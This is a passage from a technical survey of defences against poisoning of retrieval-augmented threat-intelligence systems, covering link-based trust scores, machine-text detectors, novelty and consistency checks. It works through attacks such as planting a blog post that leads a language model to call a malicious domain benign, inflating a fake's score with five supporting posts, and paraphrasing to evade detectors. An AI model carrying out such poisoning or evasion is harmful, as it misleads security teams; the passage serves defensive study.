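α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [ w(c,d) / W(c) ] × α(c)

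The sum covers every document *c* that links to *d*. The weight of that link is w(c,d), the total weight of all links from *c* is W(c), and the number of documents is *n*. The damping factor β is 0.85, so each document passes on 85% of its score, divided among the documents it links to.

Old documents have had more time to attract links, so AuthRank reduces their scores:

α′(d) = α(d) × max(0, 1 − λ × (t − r))

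Here *t* is the document's age in months and *r* is the period during which it keeps its full score. With λ at 0.01, the document then loses 1% of its original score each month, reaching zero 100 months after that period ends.

The last part is author credibility, γ(d), which is the average credibility of everyone who wrote *d*. Each author's credibility, C(x), is the average α′ of their earlier documents. AuthRank adds α′(d) and γ(d), then rescales the sums so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Because C(x) is an average, publishing many posts that nobody supports doesn't raise it. This is a clear improvement on the provenance score of Mitra and colleagues.

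Jia and colleagues first tested the method on MS MARCO, a set of general questions and answers, with one to five poisoned documents per question. AuthRank improved answer accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases. The data had no dates or authors, so only the link scores contributed.

They then built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies, news outlets and Wikipedia, and asked five questions about four known attacker groups. For each question they planted ten false passages, such as one claiming that the Russian group Cozy Bear was Chinese. The system answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. For the four it answered, the highest-scoring genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the highest-scoring false one between 0.25 and 0.33.

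These groups are famous, so the collection already contained genuine reports that supported each other. For two of the four correct answers, the top source was Wikipedia, which an attacker could edit. Jia and colleagues call the five cases illustrative and not statistically meaningful.

The last case is closer to a real emergency. An attacker plans to use a new domain for malware and first publishes a blog post about it. The post's invented author, a security chief at a made-up company, declares the domain harmless and advises readers to suppress alerts about it. No other document mentions the domain. Without AuthRank, the language model called the domain benign based on this post alone. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05 and fell below an unrelated legitimate document, and the model correctly answered that it didn't know.

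### Five fake supporters

Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about AuthRank. One who does can publish supporting posts as well as the fake. Call the base value (1 − β)/n *b*. A supporting post with no links to it scores *b*, and if it links to only one document, it passes on 0.85*b*. Before the adjustments for age and author, a fake with five such supporters scores:

b + 5 × 0.85b = 5.25b

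A true report with two supporters of the same kind scores:

b + 2 × 0.85b = 2.7b

Five short posts are enough to give the fake nearly twice the score. Genuine supporters can even contribute less than fake ones, because a vendor's report that continues ten earlier reports equally passes only 0.085*b* to each, while the attacker's posts can be about the fake alone.

The true report can overtake the fake if its supporters are well supported. If its two supporters each scored 5.25*b*, the report would score 9.9*b*. But the attacker can also add support for the fake's supporters. Five supporting posts with five supporters each would raise the fake's score to 23.3*b*, using 30 extra posts in total.

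In practice the attacker has less control than this, because a language model determines which documents count as linked. In Jia and colleagues' test, the ten passages planted for each question didn't get high scores, but they were written to be retrieved, not to continue one another. GRAGPoison's supporting texts show that attackers can tailor their writing to a graph's structure when they have a reason to.

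A more basic reason to be careful with links is that popular sources are often not the accurate ones. Dong and colleagues found that 14 of 15 gossip websites were among the top 15% of all sites by PageRank, though all 15 were in the bottom half for factual accuracy. They also checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

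Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, tried to fix this by including contradictions as well as support. Trusted documents start at 1 and all others at 0.5. Each document's score then moves towards a value based on the average score of the documents that support it, minus the average score of those that refute it:

new score = 0.15 × starting score + 0.85 × (support − refutation + 1) / 2

Averaging stops an attacker from gaining trust through numbers alone, but it lets a single accomplice raise a post's score substantially. If support counts in both directions, two unknown posts that support only each other settle at 0.87, because the formula maps that value to itself. Four documents in the paper's sample output have this score (0.8696). An honest report with no links stays at 0.5. If one of the two posts also contradicts the honest report, that post settles at 0.78 and the honest report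 falls to 0.17.

Jia and colleagues avoided negative links because attackers could use them to push down legitimate documents. They also found that in ClaimTrust a false claim could gain authority by appearing among many true ones. ClaimTrust's own test gives little reason to accept these risks. With 814 political news articles and 200 questions, the expected answer appeared in 1.5% of responses both with and without the trust scores, although a language model's rating of the responses rose from 0.36 to 0.41.

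### Starting from sources the team already trusts

One remedy is to give the base value only to a short list of trusted documents. PageRank then spreads trust from that list, so five unknown supporters with a score of 0 pass on 5 × 0.85 × 0 = 0. Jia and colleagues suggest a similar method using a small set of verified authors, but they haven't tested it.

In a memory shared by two people, Fei and colleagues tried starting the spread only from the records of the person asking. More than half the questions needed something the other person had said, and the share of relevant records that reached the top five fell from 39.5% to 21.2%. The attack still worked on some questions. Limiting each writer to a quarter of the links from any entity lowered this share by only two points, but it weakened the attack without stopping it.

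The proposed solution is to count a writer's link only if it touches one of that writer's own records. This rule lost no relevant records and worked almost as well as deleting the attacker's links by hand. But it addresses a different attack, in which someone adds links between other people's records. Each of the five fake supporters links from its own post, so the rule would count all five links.

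Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from documents that users have marked as reliable or unreliable. Their system links documents that share a source. It also uses natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. It then chooses scores τ between 0 and 1 that make this total as small as possible:

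Σ w(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting pairs

+ Σ w(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over contradicting pairs

+ Σ (τᵢ − yᵢ)² over marked documents

The first line pulls the scores of documents that support each other together, and the second pushes the scores of documents that contradict each other apart. In the third, *y* is close to 1 for a document marked reliable and close to 0 for one marked unreliable. The weight *w* is the system's confidence in each link.

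Suppose the fake, which has five supporters, contradicts the true report, which has two. Before an analyst marks any document, the total is zero if the fakes score 0 and the true reports score 1, but it is also zero if those scores are reversed. The links show which documents belong together, but not which group is right. If an analyst then marks one of the fake supporters as unreliable, all six fakes drop towards 0 and the three true reports rise towards 1. The extra posts now hurt the attacker, because marking any one of them as unreliable lowers the scores of the rest.

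Li and Chen tested this on three sets of general questions, half of which had planted contradictory documents. With 30% of documents marked, the share of factual documents among the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%. Answers still improved when 40% of the marks were wrong.

Those results probably overstate the benefit for a security team. In two of the three sets, Li and Chen invented the sources and gave each one only factual or only contradictory documents, so a source link never joined a factual document to a contradictory one. In one comparison on those two sets, the factual share was 51% with no scores, 62% with the marks alone, 79% after spreading the marks through the NLI links, and 92% with the source links as well. The 79% is the safer guide, because a hijacked publisher or a blog that copies true reports mixes true and false documents. The wrong marks were also random, whereas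 an attacker with a user account would wrongly mark the documents that mattered most.

Jia and colleagues also suggest requiring agreement from several authors. This helps only if the authors are independent, since one person can invent five authors. If a team discovers that one operator controls all five supporters and counts them as one, the fake's score drops from 5.25*b* to 1.85*b*, below the true report's 2.7*b*. Shared registration details, publication times or unusual mistakes could reveal the connection. Shared correct claims are weaker evidence, because honest sources agree on those too.

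### The first honest report

AuthRank's links run from later documents to earlier ones, so a new report has no supporters on the day it appears. Its link score is exactly *b* whether it is true or false, and only author credibility can separate a true report from a fake. That helps a vendor with a long record, but not a newcomer who has found something important.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that AuthRank holds back new reports from unknown authors for the same reason it holds back poisoned documents. They call this a real drawback because first disclosures matter most in threat intelligence. They did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses legitimate first disclosures, so its success with the attacker's domain is hard to interpret. If an unknown researcher had published the first warning that the domain was malicious, the system might well have answered "I don't know" then too.

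The other methods have the same difficulty. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues describe truth discovery as especially hard in a crisis, when few people can report first and nobody knows anything about the sources. In the GreyFinch calculation, giving unknown sources a starting accuracy of 1/11 would give each a weight of 1. Unknown blogs could then never outvote anyone, however many there were, but an honest newcomer's report would also have no effect. In Li and Chen's method, a report with no links and no marks doesn't appear in the total, so its score stays at its starting value.

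A team could use its own archive to measure how often true reports score too low. It would score each old report using only what the graph held on the day of publication, then count the reports that fell below the threshold but later proved true. The result would depend on how many first disclosures come from people the team has never heard of, which probably varies a lot between teams.

Until someone does this, a low score on a new report shouldn't count as evidence against it. The Admiralty code uses 5 for "improbable" and 6 for "cannot be judged", but AuthRank gives low scores to both discredited and unsupported reports. Storing the amount of evidence next to the score would let an analyst see, for example, that a warning about a new domain scored 0.05 because nobody else had written about it yet.

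## Checking new text for machine authorship and novelty

A trust score depends on who published a report. A pipeline can also check the text itself before extracting anything from it. Two easily confused checks are estimating whether a language model wrote the text and measuring how novel its content is.

Neither the authorship check nor the novelty check establishes whether a report is true, although people often treat the authorship check as if it did. Drexel University's *Decepticons Attack! Attacking and Defending Cyber Defense Systems Using Transformers*, a student project, set out to classify threat intelligence as "human-written or fake". Those categories don't cover a lie that a person wrote or an honest report that an analyst drafted with a language model.

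### How detectors recognise machine text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and usually choosing a likely one. Machine text therefore tends to be more predictable to another language model than human text is. The simplest detectors measure this predictability, but they also flag formulaic human writing, such as security advisories.

Two widely used detectors try to correct for this. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text with alternatives that a model might have written in the same places:

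score = (log p(text) − average log p(alternatives)) / standard deviation of log p(alternatives)

A high score means that the author kept choosing words that a model rates as likely. Binoculars uses two models. It divides how unlikely the text is under one model by how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so it has less effect on the ratio.

A trained classifier instead learns from texts labelled as human-written or machine-written. It picks up whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may have nothing to do with authorship. In several scientific collections, line breaks alone were enough to tell the two groups apart.

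Watermarks work differently because the company that runs the model has to add them, which is why Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, leave them out of their tests. The model slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how often those tokens appear. An attacker can download an open model and run it without a watermark, so a missing watermark doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a report.

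### Detectors trained on threat reports

Looking for linguistic errors, as Ranade and colleagues suggested in 2021, no longer works well because later models make few of them. *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms* (2025) describes fakes from a fine-tuned six-billion-parameter model as free of grammatical errors. Ten security practitioners who judged 30 items, half of them fake, were right 58.7% of the time.

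Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected*, built a public dataset for detecting machine-written threat intelligence because none existed. They fine-tuned a language model on cybersecurity texts, had it write synthetic threat intelligence, and asked crowdworkers to judge the results. The crowdworkers could not tell generated from genuine items, whether or not they had a background in computer science. The team then ran existing misinformation detectors on the data to set a baseline for later work. According to Jia and colleagues, Huang's team concluded that detection needs several steps.

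Classifiers can do much better than people, but their accuracy depends heavily on which texts they are tested on. In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small open model, on a personal computer. They gave it the first dozen or so words of genuine threat reports and had it continue them with realistic but manipulated details. Their classifier was right 98.5% of the time on texts like those in its training data. On output from TinyLlama without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 88.5%, and the classifier missed 19% of the machine text.

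They also selected 50 of the most realistic generated samples and 50 genuine ones. Their first classifier labelled all 100 as generated, apparently because the samples were shorter than its training texts. They added a second classifier for short texts and gave the same samples to 21 people (11 cybersecurity students and 10 professionals) and four general-purpose language models.

| Judge | Generated texts caught (of 50) | Genuine texts wrongly flagged (of 50) | Accuracy |
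|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| Combined classifier | 50 | 16 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 17 | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 20 | 4 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 4 | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 9 | 87% |

The combined classifier caught every generated text but also held 32% of genuine texts for review. Pietrzak and colleagues consider this better than missing fakes. For a team that depends on early warnings, delaying that much genuine intelligence may well be worse. The researchers also chose the point for switching between the two classifiers partly by testing it on these samples, so the 84% figure is probably too high.

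*GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms* found a similar trade-off. One classifier caught 99.2% of 4,982 texts generated by two commercial language models but accepted only 80.9% of 5,381 genuine reports. Classifiers fine-tuned on threat intelligence beat the methods based on token probabilities.

The paper's own classifier made mistakes that are more worrying than its scores. It rejected a genuine warning about "a potential threat to critical infrastructure in several countries", probably because the text gave no details. It accepted a fabricated claim that hackers had broken into the world's largest power control systems and would strike within 72 hours. Early warnings are often vague because nobody knows the details yet, but an attacker can invent as many details as necessary.

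### What rewriting does to detection

The detectors do best on text that a model wrote from scratch, but people also use models to polish their own drafts. Perrone and Romano took 1,800 human texts, including news articles and stories, and had four small open models produce several versions of each. They set every detector to flag no more than 1% of the human originals.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
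|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% flagged | 93.5% flagged |
| Written by a model, then rewritten by it | 78.3% flagged | 83.0% flagged |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% flagged | 15.1% flagged |

An attacker could take a genuine report, change a fact and have a model rewrite the rest. The result would resemble the texts in the last row, most of which the detectors miss.

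Text from newer models is harder to detect. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested detectors on 92 passages from US government agencies, including news from the standards agency NIST and speeches from the Federal Reserve. Language models rewrote each passage in stereotypical machine prose. The detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5. On the rewrites by 2026 models, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored 0.37 and 0.39, which means that more often than not they rated a human text as more machine-like than a machine rewrite.

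A general-purpose decision model called Jev did much better when asked who had produced each text. Its AUROC was 0.94 on the full set of rewrites, and 0.86 after another model reworked them to sound human. But at its ordinary threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24% of the human originals as machine-written. Government prose resembles security advisories more than short stories do, so a team should expect similar mistakes.

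Rewriting machine-generated text doesn't always help an attacker avoid detection. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light paraphrasing by a small model made ChatGPT's text no harder to detect, and often easier, because the second model left its own patterns. Heavier rewriting moved detection scores towards the middle of the range, where the result is undecided. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that two commercial detectors often classified text as human-written when it came from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

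*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a defense that paraphrases every incoming text before scoring it, so that the attacker no longer controls the exact wording. This weakened detection because the paraphraser overwrote the signal that the detector uses. With five paraphrases per document, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on ordinary machine text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attacker had already paraphrased.

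### Why authorship is weak evidence of falsehood

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would do little to identify false reports. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 incoming reports are false, and that language models drafted 90% of the false reports and half the true ones. The detector would flag 9 false reports and 495 true ones. A flagged report would have a 1.8% chance of being false, compared with 1% before the check.

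The assumption that honest publishers use language models is realistic. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that producing threat intelligence is the most empirically studied use of these models in the literature it covers. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues tested models on the three stages of an analyst's work: choosing what to read, searching for more and drafting the report.

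Their results do give one reason to check machine-written reports more closely. The models left out important details and got others wrong, such as the addresses and file fingerprints that reveal an attack. *HalluCVE* is a benchmark for the same kind of error in models that write about vulnerabilities. Such mistakes can damage a graph as much as lies, but a careful team can catch them by checking the details, as it would for human authors.

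A detector of machine authorship would miss lies written by people. The false alert from the hijacked Associated Press account was posted in 2013, years before language models could write a convincing one. *Beyond speculation* (2025) found a growing amount of machine-written text in collections of real disinformation, but the collections also contained text written by people.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, explain why better detectors of machine-written text won't solve the problem of fabricated claims. Style can help expose a human liar because people write differently when they are trying to deceive, but a language model's style stays the same whatever its user intends. They built two tests in which legitimate and malicious users relied on the same model to complete or edit text, and style-based detectors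 could not tell the legitimate text from the malicious text.

Writing style can still help catch impersonation. If a researcher has written in the same style for ten years and a new post reads very differently, someone may have taken over the account. Or the researcher may have started using a language model, so it is more sensible to contact them than to reject the post.

### Measuring novelty

A novelty check ignores the author and compares the content with what the team has stored. For whole documents, it can use embeddings. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. Document novelty is then:

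document novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any stored text

The check can also run after extraction, on the entities and triples from the report:

claim novelty = (unseen entities + unseen triples) / (all entities + all triples)

Consider three new reports. The products and malware in the first and third are invented, as are all the similarity values.

The first report is genuine. A researcher has found a flaw in a mail server called PostRoom, and new malware called Larkspur that exploits the flaw and uses PowerShell. The graph already holds PostRoom and PowerShell but not the flaw, Larkspur, or any of the report's three triples, so five of the report's seven items are new.

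The second is a false report about OceanLotus, a well-known espionage group. Its false claims come from a fake in *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms*, which placed the group in Russia and added the United States and Iran as targets. The report also repeats two facts from the graph, that OceanLotus targets China and uses a program called regsvr32.exe. All six entities are already in the graph, but three of the five triples are new.

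The third report paraphrases an old advisory about AcmeVPN. The original advised customers to install version 4.2, which fixed a flaw. The paraphrase names version 4.1 instead, which is still vulnerable. All eight of the report's entities and nine of its ten triples are in the graph.

| Report | Highest similarity | Document novelty | New items | Claim novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine report of a new flaw | 0.62 | 0.38 | 5 of 7 | 71% |
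| False report on OceanLotus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3 of 11 | 27% |
| Paraphrase with one altered fact | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 of 18 | 6% |

A team that held back every report with a document novelty above 0.3 would hold back only the true one. The altered paraphrase would pass as something the team already knew, even though a customer who followed it would stay exposed.

The low score for the paraphrase is typical of embeddings. Wang and colleagues studied 11 commercial tools that rewrite machine text to sound human. Public leaderboards had scored the tools on embedding similarity, which barely changes when a number or name is altered. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, date, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. An honest blogger who runs a draft through such a tool could therefore publish the wrong version number.

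### Choosing what to review

Novelty is still useful for deciding what an analyst should look at first, and counting new entities and new triples separately helps. In the PostRoom report, half the entities and all the triples are new, which is normal for a discovery. In the OceanLotus report, no entity is new but 60% of the triples are. GRAGPoison's false claim that Stuxnet uses process hollowing also fits this second pattern, because it links two names that were already familiar.

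The same pattern appears when a known group really does start using a known tool, so it justifies review, not rejection. A reviewer would also see many of the pipeline's own mistakes, because the software often produces a triple that no source has stated when it misreads a sentence, and counts a familiar group as new when it fails to recognise an alias.

The review should cover every new triple, even in reports with low claim novelty, because an attacker can lower that percentage by adding true facts. Adding 30 familiar items to the OceanLotus report would lower its claim novelty from 27% to 7%, but the report would still contain the same three false triples.

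### Finding bursts of near-copies

Very low novelty is a warning sign when many similar texts arrive together. The older way to find them, which also takes less computation, is to split each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the runs. A 100-word post has 96 such runs. If someone changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 91 stay the same. The two versions then share 91 of 101 distinct runs, an overlap of about 90%.

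Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation, because 10,000 posts make about 50 million pairs. A method called MinHash reduces the work by applying perhaps a hundred hash functions to the runs in each text and keeping the smallest result from each. The share of these values that two texts have in common estimates their overlap, and the software only has to compare texts that share some values.

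A thorough paraphrase shares few runs of words with the original, so the team also needs to compare embeddings. Jia and colleagues describe TrustRAG, an earlier defence that groups documents by embedding to find large numbers of planted texts. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (Cotroneo, Natella and Orbinato, 2025) links fake news articles by the stories they repeat, because campaigns can easily change their web addresses and social media accounts. The work covered general news, but the same reasoning applies to fake security blogs.

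Genuine news also arrives in bursts. When a software maker announces a serious flaw, dozens of sites rewrite the announcement within hours. Deleting this group of similar texts would remove a real warning, so it is safer to keep them all and count them as one source, which gives analysts one alert instead of dozens.

This works best against large numbers of paraphrases like those of Shafee and colleagues. It works less well against GRAGPoison, whose supporting texts don't have to resemble one another because each connects the false technique to a different entity. It doesn't work against a single planted text such as KEPo's.

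### Finding the one changed fact

Once the software has found the closest stored text, it can compare the two in detail. For the altered AcmeVPN advisory, an analyst would see that "4.2" had become "4.1" without rereading the whole document.

Wang and colleagues built a checker that makes this kind of comparison. It extracts numbers and dates, the names of people and organisations, and quotations of at least three words. It compares numbers by value, so "$1.9 billion" matches "1,900 million", but quotations must match word for word. Two AI annotators checked its output on separate samples. They judged 84% to 100% of the flagged changes to be real, and the checker found 93% to 95% of the changes they identified. Some of the disputed flags were harmless, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years".

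A security team would have to extend the checker to cover malware names, CVE numbers, file fingerprints and network addresses, then test it again on threat reports. The checker would also need to detect a missing "not", which changes no number or name. The comparison should work well on fakes that borrow most of their text. In *GLM-Based Fake Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence Detection Models and Algorithms*, the fakes' overlap with genuine texts scored 0.931 for single words but only 0.263 for runs of up to four words.

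When the newer text differs from the older text, either may be right, because software makers correct their advisories. In the AcmeVPN case, the analyst can find out which is right by checking the maker's current advisory.

### New and true, or new and false

The hardest claims to check are those with no earlier version or advisory to compare them with. Suppose an attacker invents a flaw in PostRoom, gives it a plausible number and describes malware that exploits it. The fabrication would have the same three triples as the genuine report, with the same five new items out of seven, so no novelty formula could distinguish them. Trust scores often can't distinguish them either, since they tend to be low for any first report from an unknown author.

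Checking a report against outside sources can penalise true reports of new threats. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris) presents VeraCTI, which treats all information as false until proven. It searches for related articles and looks up a report's addresses and file fingerprints in services such as VirusTotal. On 150 authentic, generated and mixed reports, its F1 was 0.88, with high accuracy on complete fabrications and moderate success on partly altered genuine reports. But VeraCTI also flags addresses missing from outside databases, so it would flag a server that attackers had only just set up, even if the report was true.

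Until evidence arrives, a team can store the claim as unconfirmed and choose a response that does little harm if the claim is false. Watching the PostRoom server more closely takes little effort, whereas disconnecting it would stop the company's email, which may be what the attacker wants. Claims that would make a team less vigilant, like the fake blog post about a malicious domain in Jia and colleagues' test, need more caution. The team can leave its alerts on while it waits for confirmation, and if the claim is true, the team loses only the time spent reading them.

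## Checking claims for consistency

A novelty check can't tell an invented flaw from a newly discovered one. A consistency check can look for contradictions between a claim and the rest of its source document, the graph's schema, other claims in the graph, or outside records such as a software maker's advisory. An attacker writes the document, can read a public schema, and may have planted some of the claims in the graph, but usually can't edit the advisory.

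In the earlier invented example, the malware Larkspur exploits a flaw in the mail server PostRoom. Here the flaw is CVE-2026-0000, and the maker fixed it in version 7.4. An attacker who wants customers to stay exposed publishes a blog post claiming that version 7.3 came out on 3 March 2026 and removes the flaw, so customers who have installed that version need to do nothing more.

### Within the document

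A program can collect every date, version number and product name in a report and compare them. It would flag a report that dates the release of version 7.3 to March in one paragraph and May in another, or that describes an attack using software that didn't exist at the time.

For sentences without such details, a team can use natural language inference (NLI), which estimates how likely one text (the premise) is to support or contradict another (the hypothesis). A 40-sentence report has 780 sentence pairs, so it makes sense to compare only sentences that mention the same entity.

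The PostRoom post passes the check because its few statements about one product don't contradict each other. The attacker can also run the same program before publishing and correct whatever it flags, so the check mostly catches careless fakes and honest mistakes.

NLI can also test whether a text supports the triple the pipeline extracted from it. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues use the source passage as the premise and the triple, written out as a sentence, as the hypothesis. This would catch the errors RelExt makes by ignoring the word "not". *GraphMERT* (2025) separately checks whether the triple is well formed, because a triple can be a garbled version of a fact in the passage.

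Recent extraction software does well on this test. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), only 2.4% of 6,014 triples went beyond their evidence or distorted it. Hakim and Song found that about half the triples in their study were wrong, but they used a stricter test, counting a triple as wrong if it didn't match an annotator's. Teams may not need a large model for this work, since in *XQDT* (2026) models trained to spot missing, extra and incorrect triples beat much larger language models that had only received instructions.

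However, the blog post fully supports the triple "PostRoom 7.3 removes CVE-2026-0000". The pipeline has read the lie correctly.

### Against the schema

Two W3C languages can express a schema's rules. SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) tests data against a list of requirements and reports each violation. A rule for software versions might look like this:

```
:VersionShape  a  sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  :SoftwareVersion ;
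    sh:property [ sh:path :number ;     sh:pattern "^[0-9]+[.][0-9]+$" ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path :releasedOn ; sh:datatype xsd:date ; sh:minCount 1 ] ;
    sh:property [ sh:path :removes ;    sh:class :Vulnerability ] .
```

A version number must look like "7.3", every version needs a release date, and anything a version removes must be a vulnerability. The pipeline turns the blog post into this:

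```
:PostRoom-7-3  a  :SoftwareVersion ;
    :number      "7.3" ;
    :releasedOn  "2026-03-03"^^xsd:date ;
    :removes     :CVE-2026-0000 .

:CVE-2026-0000  a  :Vulnerability .
```

SHACL finds no violations. It would also find none if the post named version 7.4, which would make the claim true.

OWL (Web Ontology Language) is designed for drawing conclusions, so it treats odd data differently. Suppose the schema declares that whatever a version removes is a vulnerability, and a post claims that PostRoom 7.3 removes Larkspur. OWL software concludes that Larkspur is a vulnerability. It reports a contradiction only if the schema also rules out anything being both:

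```
:Malware  owl:disjointWith  :Vulnerability .
```

OWL also accepts a version with no release date, because the date may exist somewhere else. SHACL is therefore usually better for screening new claims.

Some pipelines have a language model repair the violations. *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* (2026) describes one for a graph about scientific machine-learning models. A SHACL check found that the entry for one model didn't name its pretraining dataset. A language model corrected the entry, and the software repeated the check and correction until no violations remained. In threat intelligence, the same loop could help a poorly fabricated claim pass the check by filling in its missing details, so a team should keep a record of the original violations.

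A high pass rate can also be weak evidence that a graph is accurate. *Coherence by Construction* (Fahim and Hossain, 2026) scored STIX graphs against eight rules, such as one requiring every campaign to have both an actor and a target. Graphs with random connections passed 67% to 72% of the rules on average, partly because a rule about campaigns passes automatically if the graph contains none. Excluding these automatic passes lowered the average to between 46% and 50%. In the same study, a language model that wrote STIX objects one at a time invented an attack technique called "gravitational flux exchange", and the file still received a full score for following the standard.

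### Against the graph

A query can find existing claims about the same flaw, and an NLI model can compare each one with the new claim. The result for the PostRoom post depends on what the graph happens to contain:

| Existing claim in the graph | Comparison with "PostRoom 7.3 removes the flaw" |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a fix | Nothing to compare |
| PostRoom 7.4 removes the flaw | No contradiction, because both versions could remove it |
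| PostRoom 7.3 has the flaw | Contradiction |
| PostRoom 7.4 is the first version without the flaw | Contradiction |

A consistency check is much more useful when the graph stores the affected versions and the first fixed version. A graph that stores only "7.4 removes the flaw" lacks the detail needed to expose a fabricated claim.

A consistency rule can allow only one first fixed version per flaw. The rule needs care, because a vendor that supports two product lines might fix the same flaw in both 7.4 and 6.9, and two true claims would then break it. The graph also has to link different names for the same thing. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of PlugX and Korplug, two names for the same malware family. If the graph stores them separately, the software won't compare a claim about PlugX with what the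 graph holds on Korplug.

### KGV: checking reports against a graph

*KGV* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) checks threat reports in this way. Its graph stores paragraphs instead of entities. It connects two paragraphs if they are next to each other in a document, share a keyword, or have embeddings with cosine similarity above 0.8.

A language model first lists the report's key points about the attacker, the method and the time of the attack. It splits each point into separate claims and turns the claims into triples. It then retrieves related triples from the graph and checks whether they support each claim.

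To test KGV, Wu and colleagues collected 1,000 reports in 200 groups of five, each group about one attacker organisation. They checked one report per group and used the other four as evidence. The 200 checked reports contained 864 points, of which 211 were false. A language model wrote the false material. The researchers then edited it and discarded any that didn't closely resemble the true material.

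| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 93.6% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| KGV without the graph | 91.2% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| KGV | 98.7% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

The graph clearly helped. So did splitting points into claims and searching by triple, which together reduced wrong judgements from 112 to 22. If the scores measure how well KGV identifies true points, it accepted about 8 of the 211 false points and rejected about 16 of the 653 true ones. By the same measure, a program that accepted everything would have an F1 of 86%, because three quarters of the points were true. The comparison with GPT-4 is more reliable than those with some older methods, because for two of these the paper gives an F1 higher than both precision and recall, which is impossible.

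A security team shouldn't expect 98% on its own graph. Every report in the test came with four others on the same organisation, whereas there may be no other reports on a new group. The evidence was also supposed to be free of false reports. In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues say they removed false samples before building the graph. The later version describes the 800 evidence reports as verified, but its table implies that 370 are false. Either way, the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker has planted some of the evidence.

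The worked examples show a more basic problem. KGV treats missing evidence as evidence against a claim. For example, it found no triple supporting the claim that the group BlackTech "establishes persistence" (keeps its access to a system), so it reported an error in the claim. Another claim was that the group APT43 uses SQL injection. KGV marked this as inaccurate because the graph contained a triple about APT43 using spear-phishing (targeted fake emails), although a group can use both.

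If the graph held nothing about a fix, KGV would probably reject the PostRoom post, but it would also reject the maker's genuine advisory on the day it came out.

### How well models check single triples

Other researchers have tested language models on individual triples, mostly outside security. In *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, Adam and Kliegr (2024) told the model to ignore its own knowledge and use only passages from Wikipedia or a web search. They tested 1,719 true biomedical statements and as many false ones. Precision was 88% and recall was 44%, so the model accepted about 6% of the false statements and failed to confirm 56% of the true ones. Adam and Kliegr concluded that people still need to oversee the process.

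A more recent test, in *Beyond Questions* (2026), had a similar weakness. It used an NLI model to compare triples with retrieved passages. The false triples were true ones from Wikipedia with the object replaced by that of another triple with the same relationship. The model accepted only 2.2% of the 3,065 false triples. It confirmed 91% of the true triples from Wikipedia but only 56% of those from other web pages, mainly because the search missed the relevant passage or the triples were poor.

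The 2.2% is encouraging, but swapping in a random object often makes a claim absurd. An attacker would choose a near miss, such as version 7.3 instead of 7.4. The 56% is probably closer to what a threat-intelligence team would see, since new threats don't have Wikipedia articles.

Using two models makes the check stricter. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) kept a triple only if two models from different developers both judged it correct in the context of a textbook. This removed 1,843 of 8,000 triples. The check depends on a good textbook. *GraphMERT* likewise assumes a trustworthy source with no conflicting information, an assumption that is hard to meet with threat reports. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) found that language models still struggle when evidence conflicts or is missing, even if they can search for more.

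### When two claims conflict

Suppose the graph already holds "PostRoom 7.3 has the flaw", and the NLI model finds that the blog post contradicts it. At least one of the two claims must be wrong, but this result doesn't show which. The model would find the same contradiction if the older claim were the fake, so the result gives no reason to prefer the claim that arrived first.

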